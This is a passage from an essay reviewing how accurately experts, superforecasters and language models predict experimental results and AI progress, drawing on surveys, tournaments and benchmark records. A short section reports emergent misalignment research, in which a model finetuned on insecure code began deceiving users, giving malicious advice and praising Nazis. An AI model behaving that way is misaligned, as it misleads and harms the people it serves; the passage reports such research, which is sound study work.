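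Some of this success may come from a simple cue. Gordon and colleagues found that a study's original p-value, a measure of how easily chance alone could have produced its result, was related to whether the study replicated. A forecaster can use that cue without any intuition about how people behave. New hypotheses have no original p-value to use. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes in the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's next-generation social science programme* describes 39 participants predicting the results of tests of 22 new hypotheses. It found little evidence that they could predict them, although the study was too small to rule out some skill.

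Experience in making such forecasts hasn't clearly helped either. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), experienced forecasters classified 61 percent of claims correctly and beginners 69 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Cancer researchers did much worse. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 experts to predict the results of replications of experiments on mice. On average, the experts gave a 75 percent chance that a replication would find a statistically significant effect and a 50 percent chance that the effect would be as large as the original. Neither happened in any of the five replications that had results. The experts' Brier score was 0.40, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering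 50 percent every time. The more confident they were, the worse they did, which is another example of the illusion of validity. They also did slightly worse on studies close to their own research, though that difference could be due to chance.

Because all five replications failed, lower forecasts were always more accurate in this study. It can't show whether the experts would have given higher probabilities to findings that replicated. Some of the replications may also have failed partly because another laboratory's methods are hard to repeat, a difficulty the experts seem to have underestimated.

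### The order of effects and their size

DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academic experts and non-experts to predict how much effort people would put into a simple task under 15 treatments, which varied the pay and the psychological incentives. The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96 percent of the individual forecasts. As a group, experts predicted the results better than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the treatments. The experts' citations, academic rank, field and experience with similar experiments were unrelated to their accuracy. Averaging many experts' forecasts is therefore a better way to get an accurate prediction than looking for the most eminent expert.

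In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analyzed 53,298 forecasts about 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast predicted well which effects would be larger, but forecasters overestimated the size of the effects. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, and expertise in the relevant field did not improve accuracy. As with the cancer researchers, higher confidence was associated with lower accuracy.

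Sometimes experts get both the size and the pattern wrong. Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025), in *Predicting Social Science Results*, cite an experiment on whether people return "lost" wallets:

| Money in the wallet | Economists' prediction | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 39% |
| $13 | 69% | 57% |
| $94 | 66% | 66% |

The economists correctly predicted the return rate for the wallet with the most money, but their prediction for the wallet without money was 30 percentage points too high. They did not predict the main finding, that people returned wallets more often when there was more money in them.

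Published research is probably one reason researchers overestimate effects. In the replications that the Center for Open Science reports, effects were less than half as large as in the original papers (an average correlation of 0.10, down from 0.25). Even scientists who remember the literature perfectly will therefore expect effects that are too large, since they have seen only the results that were published.

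Forecasters don't always correct their over-optimism when they see new evidence. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, people were too optimistic about a trial that found no effect, and self-described experts were particularly resistant to information that the treatment didn't work.

### Which AI idea will work

AI researchers constantly make judgments of this kind, because they have more ideas than they can test. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, and asked which had done better on a set of standard tests. They recruited 25 experts on language models, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 pairs. About two-thirds had published on their topic. The experts spent an average of nine minutes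 on each judgment.

Their competitor was a version of the language model GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 older pairs and connected to a search tool for earlier papers:

| Predictor | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 45 | 60.0% |
| Trained model | 45 | 64.4% |
| Trained model, full test set | 1,585 | 77% |
| Trained model, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% |

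The experts' majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, about as many as guessing would get. But the sample is small, and a group that was right 60 percent of the time in the long run would still do this badly about one time in twelve. The model's lead of seven pairs is an equally rough measure of its advantage.

The best experts' 60 percent accuracy isn't evidence of skill, because Wen and colleagues picked them for scoring highest on the same pairs. If five people guessed on nine pairs by tossing coins, the top scorer would get about 69 percent right on average.

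The experts might do better on typical pairs, because Wen and colleagues describe these 45 pairs as a challenging subset, and the model also did worse on them than on the full test set. Conference papers also leave out many ideas that failed completely. Experts may be good at rejecting hopeless ideas even if they can't choose between two that were good enough to publish.

The model might also have done well on published pairs by learning to detect which idea a paper favors, since authors usually present a new idea because it beat the older ones. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that the model's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. They also tested 289 other possible shortcuts, such as preferring more specialized ideas. When a shortcut would have given the wrong answer, the model was still right 68.5 percent of the time on average. They acknowledge that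 the model may rely on misleading features they didn't find. The test on unpublished ideas is the best safeguard against such shortcuts, but the model got 21 of 33 right, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 47 to 78 percent.

The 77 percent score is still good evidence that descriptions of published ideas contain usable cues. GPT-4.1 scored about 52 percent before the training, and training it only on which idea had won in each of the older pairs produced the improvement. Training it to write out its reasoning before answering did not help. An older model, GPT-3.5, improved much less from the same examples, probably because it had less information about recent research. GPT-4.1 thus combined background knowledge with thousands of cases with known outcomes, much as Kahneman and Klein would recommend for a person.

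No researcher gets that much practice. Someone who compared two ideas every week would need 115 years to see 6,000 results. Lack of practice could plausibly explain the experts' poor score, but nobody has tested this. The cues may instead be too faint or too numerous for a person to learn. Researchers could be tested directly by giving them several hundred old pairs, with the answer immediately after each, and then measuring how well they did on new ones.

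### Newer models and TasteVal

By October 2026, language models could predict the results of some experiments without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models how much a proposed change to a program would raise or lower its score in eight old machine learning competitions. The analysis covered 269 changes. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting the direction right 82 percent of the time. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results, but they were much better for some competitions than for others.

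Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When a change moved the score by two units, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. But any imperfect forecaster will look too cautious when judged on the most extreme results. Someone deciding which experiment to run knows only the prediction. The paper's figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one unit, the actual change averaged about 0.8 (0.49/0.61, the share of variation explained divided by the slope of the fitted line). By this measure, the models overestimated effects, as the social scientists did.

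No people made predictions in that study. Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with people in TasteVal, but the task was to design a series of experiments rather than predict single results. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts worked on each of eight research problems. The experts proposed experiments, an AI system wrote and ran the code, and the experts used the results to decide what to try next. Models did the same under the same limits, including 40 hours of computing on a single chip.

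To reach the same result, the best expert on each problem needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Opus 5.5 (95 percent interval, 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

The experts had quick, clear feedback, so poor conditions during the test don't explain the result. But Jaffe and Sherburn designed the problems to be easy to score, and much research isn't easy to score. When they hid the scoring method on four problems, the two models they tested used computing roughly half as efficiently. Four problems are too few to measure the drop precisely, and no experts tried this harder version.

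The strongest experts were also better at deciding whether an improvement was real. They first measured how much the results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. This habit protects researchers from drawing the wrong lesson from fast feedback. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

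People can also misjudge experiments in which they take part. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well. A random draw decided whether they could use AI tools on each task:

| Forecast or result | Change in time taken when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Outside economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Outside machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
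| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The outside experts may have been thinking of ordinary programming, whereas these developers knew their software so well that AI could help them less. The developers' belief afterwards is harder to excuse, because they had just done the work and still thought the tools had saved them time.

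Programmers learn quickly whether their code runs, but they don't see how long the same task would have taken without AI. Similarly, employers don't see how the careers of the applicants they rejected turn out. A highly skilled programmer can therefore have little idea how much an AI tool helps.

The slowdown has probably ended. In February 2026, METR reported results from a second trial, in which tasks took returning developers about 18 percent less time with AI and newly recruited developers about 4 percent less. The uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR thought the estimates probably understated the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. METR's November finding that AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research also suggests a benefit.

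### Surprise at AI safety results

Safety researchers also have to anticipate how training will change a model's behavior. Few expected emergent misalignment, for example. When researchers trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws, it also began to deceive people, give malicious advice and praise Nazis in conversations unrelated to code.

Before publishing, the team asked other people to predict the result. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who worked on the original study, says the people in this "little survey" did not expect it, and that he knows of no theory that had predicted it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by another team, also reports that the surveyed experts found the result highly unexpected.

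Surveying researchers before publication was good practice, because afterwards many people might have said that the result was obvious. But a single surprise doesn't measure how well safety researchers predict experiments, since teams have the most reason to run such a survey when they already have a startling result. If experts could predict 90 of 100 experiments and teams surveyed them only about the other ten, the experts would seem unable to predict results. Measuring their skill would require forecasts for every experiment in a series, including those with unsurprising results.

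The right prediction also depends on the model and the training data. Weaker models trained on the insecure code showed the effect much less, and one of the more affected open models, Qwen-Coder-32B, gave misaligned answers only 6 percent of the time. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a security class.

Researchers can at first draw the wrong conclusion even from experimental results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it more fragile than earlier work had implied. A few examples of good behavior initially seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once. This depended largely on a difference in the length of the training responses, and when the experimenters evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned again.

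## Surveys of AI researchers about the long run

Unlike scientists who predict experiments, people who predict when machines will be able to do all human work may wait decades for the result, so nobody can score their answers yet. A survey can still show whether experts agree, whether their answers are stable over time, and whether they answer related questions coherently. If experts give very different dates, most of them must be wrong, and if two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Agreement, stability and coherence are much weaker evidence of accuracy, because a whole field can share a mistake and repeat it consistently.

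### Four surveys by AI Impacts

The research group AI Impacts has run four surveys, led by Katja Grace, of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. The best-known question asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks about feasibility, not adoption, and assumes that science continues without major disruption. Another question asks when machines will be able to perform every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

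Each person gives three points, such as the years by which they see a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's points and average the curves. The table shows when the average reaches 50 percent, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*:

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | After 2121 |
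| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The fourth survey took place in December 2024 and came out in September 2026 under the headline *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Todd, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one in the month the survey came out.

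The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the 14 months before the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in those months, and experts should change their minds when they see new evidence. But the first large language models came out in the previous six years, and the forecast hardly changed. The 2023 survey also invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, although this made no notable difference to the answers.

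Other answers barely changed. In all three earlier surveys, the median respondent saw a 20 percent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines mastering every task, and an 80 percent chance within 30 years. This stability is hard to interpret. The researchers may have good reasons for these numbers, or nothing may have happened that would make them reconsider.

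### Every task or every occupation

An occupation is made up of tasks, so by the time machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, or soon after, they should be able to do every occupation too. But respondents put the date for occupations 69 years after the date for tasks in the 2023 survey, and 104 years after it in the 2022 survey.

Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and 1,714 people answered one and 774 the other, so the two groups must have held much the same beliefs on average.

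*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible explanations. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Despite the instructions, some respondents may have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, or may have pictured physical work only when asked about occupations. People asked about occupations had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Their most common choices were in computing and mathematics, close to their own work. Thinking about difficult jobs may have made full automation seem further away.

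The assumption about science can't easily explain a gap this large. Among people who gave probabilities for fixed dates, the average chance was 55 percent for machines doing every task within 40 years, but only 25 percent for machines doing every occupation within 50 years. To reconcile these figures, respondents would have to believe there is roughly a 55 percent or greater chance that a major disruption will hold back science within 50 years. It would be surprising if so many researchers believed this and nobody had noticed. The other explanations are plausible, but they all imply that answers depend heavily on what the question makes people think of.

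### A year or a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of the questions. Half of the respondents received probabilities and supplied years. The other half received numbers of years and supplied probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the raw answers from 2023, which allow a direct comparison of the medians:

| Machines can do | Chance | Years away, when people supplied the year | Years away, when people supplied the chance |
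|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 10% | 5 | 10 |
| Every task | 50% | 20 | 40 |
| Every occupation | 10% | 40 | 50 |

For every task, the predicted wait was twice as long when respondents were asked to estimate the probability. Earlier surveys found the same pattern, and nobody knows which form of the question gives more accurate answers. AI Impacts gives the two forms equal weight.

A skilled judge responds to cues in the case, and rewording the question doesn't change those cues. A weather forecaster who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of rain by noon should give matching answers whether asked for the chance of rain by noon or the time by which the chance reaches 50 percent. Rounding could explain small differences, but a difference of 20 years suggests that many respondents had no date in mind and worked one out on the spot, perhaps taking the numbers in the question as a hint about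 what was reasonable.

The questions about human extinction have a similar problem. In 2023, one group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A second group estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the median estimate was 10 percent for the second event and 5 percent for the first. The 2022 survey produced the same medians. A specific story, such as humans being unable to control AI, can feel more probable than a general statement that includes it.

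Wording can have far larger effects on people without technical training. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to humanity's existence. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the question's wording, and were much lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so wording may affect them less.

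Sensitivity to wording limits how much anyone can learn from a particular forecast date, but it doesn't prove that the forecaster knows nothing. The bushfire experts presumably knew a good deal about fires, even though their predictions changed with the presentation of the problem.

### How far the researchers agree

Researchers disagree widely even when they answer the same question in the same form. When asked how likely it is that machines will do every task within 20 years, 15 percent of respondents put the chance at 4 percent or less, and another 15 percent put it at 75 percent or more. Many may not realize how divided they are, since only 10 percent of those asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the timing.

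Forecasts also varied by background, with respondents who had attended college in Asia expecting machines to master every task 11 years earlier than the others did. Researchers everywhere read much the same papers, so this difference probably reflects something other than technical evidence.

### What defenders of the surveys say

Many critics suspect that people worried about AI are more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Grace, answers this well. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023, paid those who took part, and did not mention risk in the invitation. Fifteen percent responded, compared with 4 percent in a similar survey by another team. About 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions on extinction. The median risk estimate was also 5 percent among respondents who had given little or no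 thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

That last result is strong evidence against the charge of bias, but it is less reassuring about the number. People who can barely remember thinking about a subject are unlikely to have a considered estimate. Some of them may have answered 5 percent simply to mean "unlikely but possible."

Grace also points out that AI Impacts tested the questions by asking people to think aloud as they answered, and that it openly reports the effects of wording. Both are true, and critics can point to those effects only because AI Impacts reported them. Averaging the responses is a weaker defense, because it can't cancel an error that a question's wording causes in everyone who reads it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate, as it was when DellaVigna and Pope asked academics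 to predict the results of experiments.

Grace's best argument holds even if the forecasts are inaccurate. People used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the surveys showed this was false. A survey is the right tool for finding out what researchers believe. Grace concedes that the dates are rough estimates, but argues that every policy on AI rests on somebody's guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than a decision-maker's unstated guesses. That is reasonable when the alternative is one official's hunch, but it leaves open how much the official should rely on the 2047 forecast.

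### Three dates from one set of answers

The date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Suppose four experts see a 1 percent chance of an event by 2040 and a fifth expert sees a 96 percent chance. The mean is 20 percent and the median is 1 percent. Opinions about occupations are split in much the same way. For 2040 and 2060, most respondents' curves give very low probabilities and a minority's give high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the probabilities form two large clusters, one near zero and the other near certainty.

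Averaging the years instead of the probabilities doesn't work, because a few people give enormous numbers. The mean estimate of the time until there is a 50 percent chance of machines doing every occupation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data by pooling the questions about tasks and occupations and taking the median instead of the mean. The new results differ considerably from those of the original method:

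| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The original paper's date for occupations, 2116, is slightly different because of details in the calculation.)

Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better method here, and somewhat more confidence in pooling the questions. The case for pooling is that the date for tasks has received far more attention than the date for occupations, so the public has mostly heard the earlier date. But the pooled date, 2073, hides the contradiction between the two sets of answers, and neither question produced it. Adamczewski's advice to report a range is easier to accept, because in the pooled analysis a quarter of the experts gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1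 percent chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60 percent.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same panel every month, instead of surveying a new group every year or so. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the aim as tracking what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public believe about AI, and why. The panel also includes superforecasters.

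In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median chance of 80 percent, but their median date was 2047.

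The date of 2050 leaves out the 20 percent chance that the panel won't agree this century. Including it, the chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent, and the chance doesn't reach 50 percent until the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because it combines the medians of two separate answers.)

It is also odd that the panel's date is no earlier than the one AI Impacts found in 2023 for AI doing every task. The panel's milestone is easier in most respects. It excludes physical work, and a system can meet it while falling short on a tenth of the tasks and costing more than a person. The panelists had also seen two and a half more years of rapid progress. They may be more cautious than the AI Impacts respondents, or they may expect their colleagues to be slow to agree that AGI has arrived.

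The experts also disagree with one another. In 2025, a quarter of the experts on the panel put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

### Predicting the panel

Asking panelists to predict one another's answers caused a dispute in 2025. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each as the best match. *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that the experts had given no such probability.

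The objection is correct. Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23 percent chance that progress will be so fast that every panelist calls it rapid, and expects that otherwise none will. Both would answer 23 percent, although the first gives the rapid scenario no chance. The institute accepted the point and changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

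The 2026 question about AGI avoids this mistake because forecasters directly estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. A panel vote is useful because no instrument measures whether AGI exists, and a vote at least settles the question. But the answers combine a forecast about AI with a forecast about other people's opinions. If the panelists share a mistaken idea of AGI, a forecaster could predict their vote correctly and still be wrong about AI.

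### Whether experts differ from everyone else

The similar answers from experts and superforecasters might mean that specialist knowledge adds little on this question, as Tetlock found in politics. They might also mean that superforecasters read what the experts write. The general public expected less change than either group. On a ten-level scale of how much a technology changes society, the average forecast for AI in 2040 was 8.06 among experts, 7.89 among superforecasters and 7.25 among the public.

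For several years, the best-known evidence on this subject was a mistaken finding that experts' predictions of when human-level AI would arrive were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala reported it after analyzing 95 predictions, in the same 2012 paper that lists Shanteau's characteristics of good and bad fields for experts. The finding suggested that working in AI gave people no useful insight into its future.

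In 2016 Grace showed that this finding came from a misread spreadsheet column. Armstrong and Sotala had thought the column showed whether each person was an expert, but it recorded how the person had arrived at the prediction, for instance by relying on expert authority. AI Impacts sorted the predictions by people's actual backgrounds and found that researchers working on general AI tended to expect it sooner than other AI researchers did, and people outside the field tended to expect it later.

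The correction removes a reason to think that experts know no more than anyone else, but it doesn't show that they know more. People who expect general AI soon are more likely to make it their career, so specialists may give early dates because of who enters the field rather than what they learn there.

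## Forecasts of AI progress checked against outcomes

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2047 or 2116, but AI researchers and superforecasters have also made many shorter-range predictions about AI, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to show a pattern. Most groups underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests but predicted its effects on the wider economy more accurately.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

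From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts made predictions related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that came true:

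| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more, and both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, compared with predictions of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts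 expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. AI test scores change fast, so the overall result is weak evidence about whether a trend line would have beaten people on the AI questions.

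Four AI results are also very few, and they are closer to one observation than to four because they all depended on the rapid improvement of language models. The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so one observation favors the experts by only two to four to one. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

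Another problem with the Olympiad question is that it asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so it would still be open if AI had failed in 2025. Such questions get answered early only when progress is fast, so the first answers tend to make forecasters look too cautious.

The tournament's organizers hoped to learn whether the most accurate forecasters held different views about long-run risks. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. A relationship could still exist, since 38 questions, many of them easy, don't separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones very well. For now, neither the people most worried about AI nor those least worried can cite the tournament as evidence that they forecast better.

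### Earlier contests

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, held a contest in which professional superforecasters predicted AI progress on two tests, MATH and MMLU. They greatly underestimated it, and forecasters did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Forecasters had considered the actual results on tests such as MATH very unlikely.

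Accounts differ on whose forecasts were least accurate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind missed by the widest margins, while Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. It also reports that machine learning researchers improved by the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

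Results were more mixed on a larger set of questions. In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that the site's combined forecasts were too low for test scores and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. Forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but that could be chance. Errors in opposite directions canceled out, so the forecasts showed no sign of bias when all the questions were pooled.

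The forecasts were not very accurate either. About 70 percent of them beat a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the possible range, and their average score was well below the site's usual standard. Forecasts made about two years ahead were no worse than those made less than a year ahead. Prieto doubts that every measure reflects AI progress, since the supercomputers in one ranking mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

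AI Impacts' 2016 survey of researchers seemed to do better. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the survey, acknowledged that political experts' forecasts had been less accurate than crude statistical extrapolation. But it argued that AI might be easier to forecast because progress in many technologies is regular over the long run, even if single breakthroughs are not. Researchers could later test this argument because the survey included 32 specific milestones, many of which respondents expected within ten years.

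Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the milestones after ChatGPT came out and concluded that the experts' overall expectations had been "just right". By one informal count, the median answers implied that AI would reach about nine of the milestones by early 2023, and it had reached ten. But individual forecasts were wrong in both directions. Respondents had expected machines that could fold laundry and win at the game *Angry Birds* by about 2022, and neither had appeared. They had not expected AI to write good code or answer open-ended questions well until 2026, and it did both sooner. Some milestones were also hard to judge. For instance, an AI system had beaten 99.8 percent of *StarCraft* players but not the champions.

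The earlier survey's forecasts were good overall, but when AI Impacts repeated the survey in mid-2022, respondents predicted that several milestones were years away, and ChatGPT reached them within months.

### The record for 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted that year's AI progress in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Most had come to it through the site's newsletter and posts on X. They were mainly early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

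| Test | Score when the survey opened | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

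These forecasts were good, although an update helped some respondents. OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24 percent around the time of the survey, so a forecast of 40 percent required less foresight than it appears from the table. The respondents did worse on questions that weren't about test scores. They predicted that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) would reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did.

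The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes people with a much wider range of views. Its members were slower to expect high scores. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compares its forecasts with later results in his October 2026 review. The table combines some of his figures with the institute's own:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd, higher than most panelists) | 94% by September 2026 |
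| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% on problems from 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours (median expert), 3.5 hours (median superforecaster) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

In June 2026, Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A model can lose points on a faulty problem even if its mathematics is right, so some of the jump to 94 percent may come from the corrections. They can't explain most of it, since the score was already about 40 percent at the end of 2025, above the 32 percent forecast for the end of 2026.

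For LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, Todd gives a score of 53 percent at the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives 33 percent, which GPT-5.2 reached soon after the survey closed. A likely explanation, from a reader's comment on that article, is that the relevant set had just 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 53 percent would mean eight, so the two figures are three problems apart. The institute says its question will resolve at 33 percent or higher, even if models do worse on later sets. On either figure, the median expert's forecast for 2026 was too low, and AI had already reached the 33 percent forecast for 2030. But a difference of a few problems is weak evidence of how fast programming ability improved.

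The time-horizon forecasts went out of date while the survey was still open. The longest 80 percent time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, three days before the survey closed. Todd had predicted 6 hours by the end of the year and in October considered that prediction on track.

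Todd blames his own low forecasts partly on his compromise between the older trend and the faster one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. If a score doubles every year from 5 percent, it goes to 10, 20 and then 40 percent. Someone who sees the first rise and expects another five points a year will predict 20 percent for the third year, half the true figure. (The doubling has to stop as scores approach 100 percent.)

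Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd notes that there haven't been any. The share of work tasks done with AI was somewhat higher than most predicted, at 5.7 percent by the end of 2025 against a forecast of 4 percent. Revenue is the main exception, but a few companies can earn far more than expected without visibly changing the whole economy.

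### Mathematics

Forecasters' largest known error about AI concerns mathematics. In an AI Impacts survey in December 2024, researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

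The expert panel's forecast missed by less. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025, the median expert gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027. The median expert put the chance at 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040.

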